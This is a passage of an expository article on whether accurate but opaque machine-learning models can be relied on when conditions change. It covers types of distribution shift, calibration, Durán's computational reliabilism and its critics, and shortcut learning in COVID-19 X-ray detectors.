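# Reliability of accurate but opaque AI models when conditions change

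## What reliability, opacity and distribution shift mean

Machine-learning models filter email, read medical scans, steer vehicles and answer questions in plain language. Developers build such a model by collecting examples, choosing a flexible mathematical function, and having a computer adjust that function until its outputs fit the examples, rather than by writing out the rules themselves. The result is often very accurate, but not even its developers can explain in detail how it gets from a given input to a given output. Philosophers of science and safety engineers disagree about whether this lack of understanding matters when accuracy is high. They disagree most about cases where conditions change, because people then rely on the model for inputs that differ from those used to measure its accuracy.

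### Accuracy on a population of inputs

Take a spam filter. Grote, Genin and Sullivan, in *Reliability in Machine Learning*, describe the standard set-up. Each example pairs an input X, the text of an email and its metadata, with a label Y, "spam" or "not spam". The examples come at random from a probability distribution P, which one can picture as the whole stream of email that might reach the filter, with each kind of message as common as it really is. The accuracy of a filter f is the probability that a pair drawn from P satisfies f(X) = Y. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, write the complementary quantity, the error rate, as an average:

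R = ∫ L(y, f(x)) p(x, y) dx dy

L is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and p(x, y) is how often each pair of input and label occurs, so each error counts in proportion to how common its input is. If p changes, the same function can have a different error rate. A claim of 99% accuracy is therefore incomplete unless it names the population of inputs it applies to.

Developers estimate a model's error rate using a test set, a batch of examples that they keep out of training. If they never use the test set to choose between candidate models, the model's success rate on it is an unbiased estimate of accuracy on future inputs from P, and a larger set is less likely to give a misleading result. Grote and colleagues point out that the theory provides no guarantee once the inputs come from a different distribution.

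A model can have high overall accuracy and still perform poorly on unfamiliar inputs. In an invented example, a classifier is 99% accurate on the familiar inputs that make up 99% of what it receives, and 60% accurate on the remaining 1%, which are unlike its training data. Out of 100,000 inputs, it makes 990 errors on the 99,000 familiar ones and 400 on the 1,000 unfamiliar ones. Its overall accuracy is 98.6%, close to its accuracy on familiar inputs, but the unfamiliar 1% accounts for about 29% of the errors. A test set of 1,000 inputs would contain only about ten unfamiliar ones, too few to reveal the problem. If unfamiliar inputs grew to 10% of the total, overall accuracy would fall to 95.1%, and those inputs would account for more than four-fifths of the errors.

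Reliability is broader than accuracy. It covers how often and how consistently a model is right under stated conditions of use, and how serious its errors are. The definition includes severity because of an argument by the philosopher Paul Humphreys, which Durán reconstructs with a forensic example in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*. In the example, a face-recognition program with an excellent record of identifying suspects names an innocent person. This one error barely changes the success rate, but on Humphreys's argument it may be reason enough to stop calling the program reliable. Humphreys called such cases "statistically insignificant but serious errors", or SIS-errors.

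### Four ways for conditions to change

Distribution shift occurs when the joint distribution of inputs and labels differs between training and use. Moreno-Torres and colleagues gave that definition after finding that researchers used many names for the same thing and, worse, the same name for different things. The terms still vary, but four cases are worth distinguishing.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes, but the probability of each label given the input, p(y|x), does not. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a vision system that is used at night after its developers collected all their images by day. A pedestrian is still a pedestrian at night, so the rule that links image to label holds, but the mix of brightness and contrast is new. A model that had learned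 the true rule for all inputs would perform as well as before. Real models approximate the rule where training examples were plentiful, and may be far off elsewhere.

The frequency of the classes can also change, which is called label shift (Moreno-Torres and colleagues call it prior probability shift). In *Machine Learning Q and AI*, Raschka gives the example of a spam filter trained on data that were half spam, when only 10% of real messages are spam. The spam itself looks the same in both settings. If the filter catches 95% of spam and wrongly flags 5% of legitimate mail, then 95 of every 100 messages it flags in the training data are spam. In a real mailbox of 1,000 messages, it flags 95 of the 100 spam messages and 45 of the 900 legitimate ones, so about a third of the flagged messages are legitimate. Its accuracy is 95% in both settings, which is another reason not to judge reliability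 by accuracy alone.

In concept shift, the relation between input and label changes. Grote and colleagues mention that the COVID-19 virus mutated until many of its early symptoms lost their predictive value. A diagnostic model from the first months of the pandemic would keep giving the same diagnosis for those symptoms. Moreno-Torres and colleagues rate this as the hardest of the shifts that researchers have tackled. It is hard to detect because the inputs may look familiar, so only new, correctly labelled cases reveal the change.

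Finally, an input may belong to a class absent from the training data. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give the example of a classifier that can only answer "cat" or "dog" and receives a picture of an airplane, so either answer is wrong. They call this semantic shift, whereas Hodge and colleagues count new classes under label shift, so readers need to check each paper's definitions.

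Researchers disagree about how often these changes occur singly. Moreno-Torres and colleagues thought it rarer for the inputs and the labelling rule to change together, and considered that combination impossible to solve at the time. *Drift Happens* (2026), a study of how models fare as data change over time, states that the types of change rarely occur in isolation. Everyday cases fit the later claim better. For example, Hodge and colleagues describe a car designed for American roads and then imported to Britain, where the vehicles, the weather and the road layout all differ.

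Researchers call inputs from the same source as the training data in-distribution, and inputs from a different source out-of-distribution, or OOD. The boundary between them is not always clear. A Chinese sign is plainly OOD for a traffic-sign detector built for Europe. But Hodge and colleagues also consider a rare European sign that appears in only a handful of training images. It belongs to the detector's operational domain, the stated conditions under which the system is supposed to work, and the detector may still fail to recognise it. Grote and colleagues ask whether anyone can still draw the boundary for foundation models, which are very large models that developers train on much of the internet and then adapt to many tasks. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, still applies the same categories of shift to these models and notes that they can make unacceptable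 errors under shift. Familiarity is better treated as a matter of degree, and the 99-to-1 split in the example above is a simplification.

### Opacity

The philosophical notion of opacity comes from work on computer simulation. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given moment if the person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". The process is *essentially* opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. Humphreys contrasts simulations with traditional mathematical proofs, which mathematicians can go through step by step, leaving out the steps they find trivial. No human can do this for a simulation because the computations are too many and too fast.

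The definition's weakness is the phrase "epistemically relevant". Beisbart (2021) argues in *Opacity thought through* that it leads to a dilemma. If the steps of a computation are few and large, a scientist can learn what each one produces, so the process is not opaque. If the steps are single additions, it is doubtful that every one is relevant. Beisbart instead calls a method opaque to the degree that people find it difficult to know and to understand why its outcomes arise. Neural networks, the layered functions behind most current models, arguably escape the dilemma because their large steps are no easier to follow than the small ones. Any engineer can print a layer's output, but it is a long list of numbers that few can interpret.

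An opaque model is one whose users cannot know all the steps that matter to how it produces an output, even with full access to it. The condition about access excludes two other things that people call opacity. *How the machine thinks. Understanding opacity in machine learning algorithms* distinguishes deliberate secrecy by a company or a state, technical illiteracy in the reader, and opacity that arises from the characteristics of machine-learning algorithms and the scale at which they work. A lender can end the secrecy by publishing its credit-scoring model, and a course in statistics can remedy the illiteracy. Neither remedy helps with a network of billions of adjustable numbers, even when all of them are open to inspection. A commercial model may be both secret and opaque, and people often mistake a complaint about one for a complaint about the other.

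### Confidence, calibration and confident errors

Most classifiers attach a number to each answer. In the usual design, which Li and colleagues describe, the network computes a score for every class, and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one. The largest of these is the model's confidence, its nominal probability of being right. The cat-and-dog classifier has no "neither" class, so it divides all the probability between "cat" and "dog". It can therefore label an airplane "dog" with high confidence if the picture has some feature that separates dogs from cats.

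Confidence is useful only if it matches the facts, and calibration is the name for that match. Of all the answers that a well-calibrated model gives with 80% confidence, 80% are correct. The common measure of the mismatch is expected calibration error (ECE). As *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) explains, one sorts the n answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin B by the number of answers in it:

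ECE = Σ (|B| / n) × |acc(B) − conf(B)|

Suppose a model with many possible labels gives 1,000 answers, which fall into three bins:

| Bin | Answers | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 100 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| Middle | 300 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| High | 600 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.060 |

The weighted gaps add up to an ECE of 0.085, so confidence and accuracy differ by 8.5 percentage points on average. The model is underconfident in the low bin and overconfident in the other two. With a single bin for all 1,000 answers, average confidence would be 0.78 and accuracy 0.715, and the ECE would drop to 0.065 because the underconfidence in the low bin would cancel some of the overconfidence in the others. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) acknowledges this sensitivity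 to binning and uses a procedure that sets the number of bins from the data.

A confident error is a wrong answer given with high confidence, where the threshold for "high" depends on the use. Even a perfectly calibrated model is wrong on 1% of the answers it gives with 99% confidence. Confident errors become a problem when they cluster on inputs of a particular kind, and ECE is poorly suited to revealing such clusters. *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that a wildly incorrect prediction may have little effect on the final score. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) adds that a uniformly confident model can have a deceptively low ECE when accuracy is high.

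To illustrate both points, suppose the classifier from the earlier example reports 99% confidence on every input. Its overall accuracy is 98.6%, so its ECE is about 0.4 percentage points, which is excellent. Its confidence matches its accuracy on familiar inputs, but its accuracy on unfamiliar ones is 60%, so it is overconfident there by 39 points. Someone who sees only the confidence cannot tell the 1,000 risky answers from the 99,000 reliable ones.

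Low confidence can also have two different causes. A photograph may be so blurred that the animal in it could be either a cat or a dog. More sharp photographs in the training set would not settle which it is, and the right confidence is near 50%. Statisticians call this aleatoric uncertainty, although it is irreducible only for the given inputs, since a better camera would remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of relevant examples, as with a breed of dog absent from the training data, and more data would reduce it. Softmax confidence does not separate the two. A classifier trained on cats and dogs can give low confidence to a blurred but otherwise ordinary picture and high confidence to an airplane. Li and colleagues therefore distinguish doubt about which label fits from doubt about whether the input belongs to the training distribution.

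### Three views

All sides of the debate accept that models fail under shift, but they disagree about what would justify relying on an opaque one anyway. One view is that a good track record is enough. It draws on reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if the process behind it yields mostly true beliefs, and Durán defends a version of reliabilism for algorithms. A second view is that the grounds of an answer matter, because a model's record may depend on a shortcut, a feature that went with the right answer in the training data but may not do so elsewhere. A third view, close to the practice of safety engineers such as Hodge and colleagues, is that a model needs tested limits and the option to decline inputs outside them. Much of the disagreement is about facts. A track record would do much to justify reliance if test accuracy carried over to new conditions, and a model could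 decline in time if confident errors on unfamiliar inputs were easy to detect. The parties also disagree about how heavily to penalize a confident error, how much testing it takes to bound the rate of a rare failure, how far to trust current evaluations of language models, and whether looking inside a model finds faults that testing misses.

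## The view that a good track record is enough

People rely every day on processes they cannot explain. Most people can pick out a friend in a crowd, but few could list the features they went by. Process reliabilism, as the philosopher Alvin Goldman set it out in 1979, can count such beliefs as justified because it does not require the believer to know how the process behind a belief works, or even that it is reliable. Defenders of opaque models ask why a neural network with a good record should meet a stricter standard than eyesight.

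### Computational reliabilism

Durán (2025) gives the most detailed version of this position for software in *Beyond transparency* and calls it computational reliabilism. He contrasts it with justification by transparency, which requires someone to trace the steps by which an algorithm reached its output. In his view, a person is justified in believing an output if it came from a reliable algorithm, meaning one that gives true outputs most of the time. The evidence of reliability comes from outside the computation. He draws a comparison with the microscope, which scientists trust because its makers applied the laws of optics, its users know what they are looking at, and a trained community can accept or reject what the users report.

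"Track record" is a slightly loose name for what Durán means, which is a propensity to give true outputs over an appropriate range of cases, including cases that have not yet come up. A spam filter that has judged ten messages correctly has a perfect record, but ten messages are hardly enough to show such a propensity. Durán therefore looks for what he calls reliability indicators, which he sorts into three types.

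Technical performance covers how well people specified, coded, tested and maintained the algorithm. Developers of a program that predicts the course of a disease can compare its predictions with the records of earlier patients who had the same form of the disease. Durán's example of failure is Therac-25, a radiation-therapy machine that gave patients overdoses. Its makers had tested the software too little, its error messages were cryptic, and it had no backup safety mechanism.

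Scientific practice covers the link between the algorithm and what scientists already know. BenevolentAI, a system that searches biomedical data for new uses of existing drugs, used a graph of known relations between diseases, genes and drugs to identify the arthritis drug baricitinib as a treatment for COVID-19. Durán imagines a twin system that makes the same suggestion from patterns in data alone. He would not believe the twin's suggestion until researchers had fitted it into existing knowledge and run clinical trials.

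The last type is social scrutiny, meaning debate, replication and testing by people other than the developers. After the baricitinib result, other researchers warned that the drug suppresses part of the body's antiviral response and could expose some patients to herpes viruses. The team behind the result accepted that it applied only to some patients.

Durán, the leading reliabilist about algorithms, wants all three because accuracy alone can mislead. In 2016 the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on more than 1,850 identity photographs to separate convicted or wanted people from everyone else. They reported an AUROC of 0.954, meaning the network would rank a random photograph from the first group above a random one from the second about 95% of the time. (Durán misreads the figure as the share of faces classified correctly.) When they retrained the network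 on randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, no better than guessing, and they took this as evidence against overfitting. Durán still rejects the classifier because nothing in it connects facial traits with any theory or evidence about why people commit crimes.

### The precedent from medicine

Critics of opaque models often want an expert to show how a recommendation follows from known causes. London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, replies that much of medicine could not meet this demand. As Ratti and Zuchowski reconstruct his argument in *Can We Test AI Like We Test Drugs?*, knowledge about drugs often consists of an association between a treatment and a benefit with little theory behind it, nobody knows the mechanism of many molecules, and doctors prescribe them anyway because of randomised controlled trials, which assign patients by chance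 to a treatment or a comparison and count the results. London sees the same three features in machine learning, and infers that people can establish its reliability in a similar way.

Researchers have already run such trials on opaque models. Ratti and Zuchowski describe one in which 80,033 women attending breast screening had their scans read either by two people or by one person and an AI system. The trial didn't require anyone to know how the system reads an image, and early results showed similar rates of cancer detection and a much lower workload for the staff in the AI group.

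The alternative to an opaque model is usually a human expert, whose judgement is fallible too. London writes in *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence* that professionals routinely overestimate their own ability at diagnosis and prediction and undervalue actuarial methods, which calculate a risk from data. If an interpretable model is less accurate than an opaque one, preferring it could lead to more deaths, and some writers have called the preference a "lethal prejudice". Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard defend interpretable systems against that charge in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (2022). Blackman, reviewing the medical debate, finds a compelling case against opaque systems that act on their own, but not against all medical AI that lacks an explanation. The case against systems that act on their own does not apply to the screening trial, because a person read every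 scan.

The philosopher Maya Krishnan argues that interpretability is usually a means to another end. For example, a bank's customers may want to see inside a credit model because they suspect discrimination, but an auditor can check for that by comparing the model's decisions across groups. Explanations may also reveal less about a model than they appear to. According to HealthExec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’*, Boris Babic and colleagues point out that explanation software fits a simpler function that approximates the opaque one, but the opaque function still makes the decisions.

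Put together, these considerations suggest an argument with five premises:

1. A belief is justified if the process that formed it yields mostly true beliefs, whether or not the believer understands the process.
2. Tests, trials and scientific scrutiny can establish a model's success rate without anyone following its internal steps.
3. The success rate holds for the inputs on which people go on to use the model.
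4. Rare errors do not undo the justification, however serious they are, as long as the success rate stays high.
5. Whatever else people want from understanding a model, they can get by other means.

If all five premises are true, people may rely on an accurate model without understanding it. None of the writers above asserts all five in this form, and the objections apply much more to some premises than to others.

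### Over which inputs is the model reliable?

A model's success rate depends on the range of inputs considered, so a reliabilist has to specify that range. Durán cites the philosopher Stefan Buijsman, who considers a person who sees a model's answer, say that a photograph contains a dog, but not the photograph itself. If the relevant range is every input the model could receive, hardly any image classifier is reliable, because most possible grids of pixels are meaningless static and the classifier will still label them. Yet people seem to gain justified beliefs from such models in ordinary use, so Buijsman concludes that reliability must concern a smaller, local range.

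Whether we are justified in believing a model's answer can depend on which inputs we use to measure its accuracy. When the invented classifier from the previous section answers an unfamiliar input, its accuracy is 98.6% if measured over everything it receives, which would seem to justify believing the answer, but only 60% if measured over similar inputs.

A local range is hard to fix in a principled way. It could consist of inputs resembling the training data, but developers often leave out cases that anyone would call normal. The designers' intentions are no better as a guide, since designers can expect too much of a model or too little. Nor will "normal conditions" do, because a face classifier may work well for one group of people and badly for another whose faces are just as normal. Buijsman's own proposal is to count the cases in which the model gives, or ought to give, a similar answer,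 and among those only inputs that differ from the actual one in modest and plausible ways. (It is a looser relative of the safety condition on knowledge, which rules out error in closely similar cases.)

Buijsman does not say exactly how wide the range should be. If it is too narrow, bad methods pass. Someone who multiplies by adding gets 2 × 2 right, so the method is perfect over a range that contains only that problem. If the range is too wide, it includes the static again. Buijsman also requires that the model's success not be an accident, but he leaves the question of what makes it non-accidental for later work.

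Opacity can make it hard to tell which inputs count as similar, because that depends on the features the model uses. A new chest X-ray may look to a radiologist like earlier ones but differ in a faint mark left by the scanner. If the model relies on that mark, the new image lies outside the range in which the model is reliable, and a user who cannot know which features the model relies on may be unable to tell. Setting a sensible range may therefore take some knowledge of how the model works, although the range was supposed to let people judge reliability without that knowledge.

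Durán accepts that an algorithm may be reliable in only one place. His example is IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. It had success in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched or came close to the best judgement of local doctors. Disagreement with local doctors does not prove error, and Durán adds that reporters found many of IBM's claims exaggerated. Still, a hospital in Copenhagen could not have assumed from the American record that Watson would do as well there.

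The medical precedent is limited in the same way. Ratti and Zuchowski draw on work by London and Jonathan Kimmelman, who argue that a drug heals only under particular conditions. Trials identify the dose, timing and patients for which it works, and the boundaries beyond which it stops being useful. A doctor then judges whether a particular patient falls within those boundaries. The precedent therefore supports trusting a model within boundaries that someone has identified, which is a much weaker claim than premise 3.

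Ratti and Zuchowski also doubt that one can simply apply the method of drug trials to machine learning. Experience has shown that these trials work despite medicine's opacity and limited theory, not because of them, and machine learning has typical failures of its own. For instance, a model may rely on a shortcut, which people usually discover only when it starts to misclassify. Ratti and Zuchowski propose that developers document each model much as trials document a drug, recording the conditions under which they built it, the performance measures they chose and its intended uses.

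### Serious rare errors

Humphreys uses statistically insignificant but serious errors, or SIS-errors, to argue against premise 4. Durán reconstructs the argument and fills in the forensic example. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires expert witnesses in American federal courts to use methods with known error rates. An expert whose face-recognition program has an excellent record can call it reliable while admitting that it will occasionally be wrong. If investigators also have DNA evidence, they may catch a false match. Without it, the program's answer may decide the case. The program's success rate is the same in both situations, but a false match is far more dangerous in the second.

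The other example is the first flight of the European rocket Ariane 5, which broke up about 37 seconds after launch. The rocket left its path because its guidance software could not convert its horizontal velocity from a 64-bit number to a 16-bit integer, as the value was too large to fit. Engineers had reused the software from Ariane 4 without properly checking that it suited the new rocket's flight. Durán notes that the system had worked on every earlier occasion, so it was reliable if judged only by how often it had worked.

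A program can produce a false match even under the conditions in which it was tested, but the Ariane 5 failure is better understood as a case of distribution shift. Ariane 4 never reached the velocities that caused the failure, so its flights could not show how the software would handle them. The error was statistically insignificant only because the flights counted were Ariane 4's. On Ariane 5's trajectory, the same overflow would presumably have occurred on every launch. Some errors that seem rare are therefore frequent under conditions that nobody has tested.

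Ariane's software was not opaque in the sense used here, either. Investigators traced the failure to a single conversion, and checking that module against the new flight path would have exposed the problem. Nobody made that check, so being able to inspect the code did not prevent the failure, but it did let investigators find the cause afterwards. If the software had been a large neural network, they might have learned only that it had failed.

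### Durán's reply

Durán grants that SIS-errors are a real challenge to reliabilism, but he denies that one such error must always lead people to revoke their judgement that an algorithm is reliable. He begins by distinguishing random errors from systematic ones.

A random error is a one-off fault in execution, such as two parts of a program interfering with each other because of an accident of timing. Durán compares it to a wrong guess on one exam question by a student who understands the mathematics. He calls this epistemic bad luck, and it leaves the algorithm's reliability intact. To recognise it, he proposes running the algorithm at least twice under similar conditions. If the same serious error recurs in independent runs, bad luck is a very unlikely explanation and the error is probably systematic.

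According to Durán, systematic errors arise when a reliability indicator is inadequate, incorrect or missing. An inadequate indicator is sound only under certain conditions. His example is a face-recognition program that measures distances between the eyes, nose, mouth and jaw, and that people kept using when everyone put on surgical masks. Under his remedy, conditional reliability, the old evidence supports relying on the program in the new setting only if the methods behind that evidence are reliable there too. If they are not, people should suspend their judgement that the program is reliable until the masks come off or developers install a method that can handle masks. He compares this to eyesight, which people trust to identify a barn on a clear day but not in fog.

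An incorrect indicator was never the right kind of evidence. Durán's example is the accuracy of Wu and Zhang's classifier, which measures how well it matches photographs to labels and does not bear on what makes someone a criminal. For such indicators he adds an "anti-defeat" clause, under which people may keep an indicator until a better one becomes available that would undermine their belief in the output, and then they must revise. A missing indicator is one that nobody thought to use. NarxCare, a program that scores patients' risk of drug misuse, flagged a patient named Kathryn because the records listed her pets' prescriptions under her name. No technical check covers a possibility that nobody has imagined, so Durán assigns such cases to social scrutiny. He says doctors should cross-check critical outputs, and the relevant community may overrule the other indicators.

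Durán acknowledges that his conditions will probably not cover every SIS-error, and he agrees in principle with a reviewer that any error implies some unreliability. A reviewer also pointed out that a system cannot always be run again, as with a rocket, and Durán responds by moving Ariane 5 into the class of incorrect indicators. He argues that Humphreys expects more than any theory of justification could provide, since every algorithm will err, sometimes gravely. That seems right, because we would have no doctor or witness to rely on if we rejected every source after one disastrous mistake.

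### Where the reply falls short under distribution shift

The rerun test suits faults in execution, but neural networks mostly fail in another way. Once trained, a typical image classifier gives the same answer to the same picture every time, apart from tiny numerical differences between machines. If it matches an innocent person's photograph to a suspect, it will do so again on every rerun. The test therefore counts nearly all the classifier's errors as systematic, and it cannot distinguish a mistake on one odd photograph from a failure on every photograph taken in poor light. To tell these apart, someone has to change the input, for example by trying other pictures of the same person or pictures of other people in the same light.

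Language models raise the opposite problem, because their output is often partly random. Suppose a model gives a particular wrong answer to a question 30% of the time. After one such error, a single rerun has a 70% chance of producing something else. A user who then blamed the error on bad luck would be wrong, because the model has a stable tendency to make it. Durán is not committed to this inference, since he says only that repetition is evidence of a systematic error, but users would need more than one rerun to avoid drawing it.

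Conditional reliability is a larger concession, because it means that old evidence counts in a new setting only when the methods behind it are reliable there. A good record then gives no justification of its own once conditions change. People first have to establish that the methods still work, which is what they hoped to learn from the record. The rule is sensible, but accepting it means giving up premise 3 as a general claim. It also leaves a practical problem, because users can suspend judgement only if they notice the change. A surgical mask is easy to see, but the inputs may look the same as before after a change in a hospital's scanner settings or in what a symptom indicates.

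Another weakness is that the diagnosis comes late. Nobody knew an indicator was missing until Kathryn's case came to light. Durán's categories explain such failures well and help people decide what to repair, but they give little warning. Whether trust is suspended or revoked also matters little for a border guard's immediate decision, since the guard should not act on the program's answer in either case. The distinction matters later, when somebody has to decide whether to bring the program back or replace it.

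### Whether outside evidence is enough

Alvarado's *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism* (2024) raises three difficulties, mostly for premise 2. One is how warrant passes from the indicators to an output. For example, Durán counts the past success of a general search method as evidence for BenevolentAI, which uses the method to find drugs. The method's success on other problems is some reason to expect it to search well for drugs, but a much weaker reason to believe that a particular drug treats a particular disease.

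Alvarado also argues that the internal features of an artifact are indispensable to its reliability. Durán's account seems to support this. Whether an algorithm implements accepted scientific concepts depends on how it is built, so the indicators of scientific practice are not wholly external. Developers could cite BenevolentAI's graph of diseases and drugs as evidence of such concepts, but a network that has learned its own features from raw images has no such graph, so the case for its reliability depends on performance tests and social scrutiny.

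His remaining challenge is that without some knowledge of a model's inner workings, people may not know what kinds of error to expect or where they would come from. Ratti and Zuchowski give the example of the COVID-19 model whose symptoms lost their predictive value. Doctors could have anticipated the failure only if they knew that the model relied on those symptoms, or could relate what it had learned to what they knew of the disease. This is also the main difficulty for premise 5. An auditor can test for discrimination from outside, and a trial can measure benefit, but outside evidence is a poor substitute for knowledge of the inner workings when the aim is to foresee failure under conditions that have not yet arisen. Continuous monitoring helps, but it detects a failure only after it has begun.

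### The user and the stakes

Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, accept the basic idea of computational reliabilism and extend it. They point out that Goldman's theory is about the process that forms a *belief*, and that a person has to interpret a computation's output before forming a belief from it. Their example is KIARA, a project to develop a rescue robot that police might send into a suspected bomb laboratory. If the robot's screen shows "door, 100%", a novice may take the door as certain, while an engineer who knows the system's limits will be more careful. The same output can thus be part of a reliable process for one person and an unreliable one for another. The robot also draws a radiation map, which is designed for radiation from solid objects. An officer who does not know this could misread the map in a contaminated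 laboratory, however accurate it had been in testing.

Schmidt and Blatt also reject a single threshold for "mostly true". They argue from a pair of cases familiar in philosophy. A driver sees a long queue at the bank on Friday and goes home, remembering that the bank opens on Saturdays. If a late deposit means a small fine, many people would say that the driver *knows* the bank will be open. If it means disaster, they would want the driver to check first, though the evidence is the same. Schmidt and Blatt conclude that a process needs a higher success rate to count as reliable when the moral stakes are higher, and that people may need separate limits for false alarms and missed cases. Some philosophers deny that stakes affect knowledge at all, but they could still agree that stakes affect when it is reasonable to act, which is enough for most practical purposes.

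This is a better answer to Humphreys than the rerun test. It explains why a false match matters more when there is no DNA evidence, without ruling out every program that has ever made a grave mistake. It also makes premise 2 harder to establish, because confirming a very low error rate takes very many tests.

Most users cannot do that testing, so Schmidt and Blatt want independent certifiers to do it for them. A certifier would examine the machine together with the people who operate it, and would need what Schmidt and Blatt call a construction model. This lists the system's main parts, the crucial design choices, the problems its developers foresee and the steps they have taken against them. A construction model is far less than a full explanation of each output, but it requires some knowledge of how the system works inside, so Schmidt and Blatt conclude that computational reliabilism cannot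 bypass transparency entirely. Buijsman's question about range also applies to certificates. If a certifier tested the radiation map only on solid sources, the certificate gives the officer no reason to trust the map in a laboratory full of radioactive dust.

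## The view that the grounds of an answer matter

Two models can earn the same test score in different ways. One may recognise pneumonia by cloudy patches in the lungs, and the other by a label in the corner of the X-ray. Someone who judges them by their success rates alone has no reason to prefer the first. Critics of that approach argue that the difference matters even while both models are right, because a model's grounds affect how it will do at another hospital. Some add that a user who gets a correct answer for an irrelevant reason does not really know the answer. Others add that people whose freedom or income depends on a model deserve more than a good success rate.

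The label in the corner is a shortcut because it has no stable connection with the disease. Models learn shortcuts because training adjusts a network towards whatever reduces its errors on the examples, and a label that accompanies the diagnosis as regularly as a sign of disease does reduces them just as well. The ordinary test set does not reveal the problem, because it comes from the same source and contains the same labels.

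### The COVID-19 X-ray detectors

In 2020 many research groups announced neural networks that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) noticed that the developers of several of these networks had taken their COVID-positive images from one source and their negative images from another. Any consistent difference between the sources, such as the style of the labels, would then separate the two groups, even if it had nothing to do with the disease.

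To find out how much this mattered, DeGrave and colleagues trained detectors in the same way. Their negative images were 112,120 X-rays from one American hospital, the clinical centre of the National Institutes of Health. Their positive images came from a GitHub collection of 408 X-rays gathered from scientific papers and other online sources. Only 312 of the 408 showed patients with COVID-19, so a program that labelled every image negative would have been right 99.7% of the time. AUROC is more informative here, because that program would score only 0.5 on it.

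The detectors reached an average AUROC of 0.992 on new images from the same two sources, but 0.76 on images from hospitals in the Valencia region of Spain. Guessing scores 0.5, so their advantage over guessing shrank from 0.492 to 0.26, which DeGrave and colleagues describe as a loss of half the predictive performance. (Their university's Allen School wrote in a 2021 summary that accuracy fell by half, which would be a much larger drop.) The team then trained detectors on the Spanish images, where they had expected fewer shortcuts because the positive and negative images came from the same region and one research team had published both. The AUROC of these detectors dropped further, from 0.995 to 0.70.

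DeGrave and colleagues used software that highlights the parts of an image that most influence a model's output. It sometimes highlighted the lungs, but it also often highlighted the letters that mark left and right on an X-ray, arrows drawn on the published figures, the edges of the image, the diaphragm or the outline of the heart. Radiologists do not routinely check these other features for signs of COVID-19.

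The team also edited images by hand to test the effect of such features. When they swapped the left-right markers between a positive and a negative X-ray, the negative patient's estimated probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about 50%, although the lungs had not changed. The positive patient's fell only from above 99.9% to about 99%. In another negative image, they moved the shoulders to the top corners, where they usually appear in the positive images, and the probability rose from about one in 76,000 to about 1%. As a check, the team made 1,000 similar edits with random patches of the same size, and at most four had a larger effect. These are only a few images, and the shoulder edit alone would not have changed a diagnosis, but the marker swap clearly could.

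The gap between sources remained when the team counted only patients in whom a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19. Without that restriction, the gap might have arisen because X-rays in scientific papers show unusually clear signs of the disease, whereas the Spanish patients counted as positive because of a laboratory test, whatever their X-rays looked like. The gap also remained with simpler models. According to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, the team eventually audited hundreds of models and found that changing the data made far more difference than changing the network's design.

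Some shortcuts still work at a new hospital. The detectors relied partly on how patients were standing, and positive and negative images differed in this way in the Spanish data too. Part of the 0.76 may therefore also rest on irrelevant cues, so a good result at a new hospital does not prove that a model has learned to recognise the disease. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that genuine signs of COVID-19 account for only a minority of the performance. This is plausible, but they did not measure the share directly.

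The practical harm was probably small. One of the published detectors, COVID-Net, did reach several hospitals, though perhaps only for research. DeGrave told the Allen School that clinical use of these models was probably "rare or nonexistent", because doctors normally diagnose COVID-19 with a laboratory test.

### Knowledge and safety

A reliabilist can say that the detectors were a poor source of beliefs in Valencia and a good one on the data they were built from. Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, argues that such a model is untrustworthy even where it does well. He defines trusting a model as treating its output as enough to settle what one believes. He holds that people should know the answer to a question before they settle it, stop looking for evidence and act. Knowledge requires a justified true belief that is not true by luck. A model is therefore trustworthy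 only if its users are in a position to know that its outputs are correct, and a high success rate does not guarantee that.

Many philosophers explain the absence of luck with a *safety condition*. A belief is safe if it could not easily have been false, meaning that it is true in all nearby possible situations in which the person still holds it. For a model's user, these are the similar situations in which the model gives the same output.

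Someone who looks at a stopped clock reading 8:14 when the time happens to be 8:14 forms a true belief. The belief is justified because clocks are usually right, but it is not safe, since the clock would have led to the same belief a minute later, when it was false. A detector that answers "COVID" because of a marker is similar, since it might have given the same answer if the patient's lungs had been healthy. The comparison is imperfect because, as Vandenburgh notes, the stopped clock is bad luck in the person's surroundings, whereas the detector's dependence on luck is part of how it works. The clock is also right for only one minute in 720, so the example does not settle what to say about a source that is right nearly every time.

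Vandenburgh's other example is a crash caused by a bus in a city where the Blue Bus company runs 80% of the buses, with no other evidence about whose bus it was. A court that always blamed the biggest company in such cases would be right most of the time. Yet most people think it should not hold Blue Bus liable, because the 80% figure has no direct connection with this crash. A model can also be accurate without its outputs being connected to individual cases. If 2% of patients have a disease, a model that almost never reports it will be right about 98% of the time, even if its outputs have nothing to do with anyone's health.

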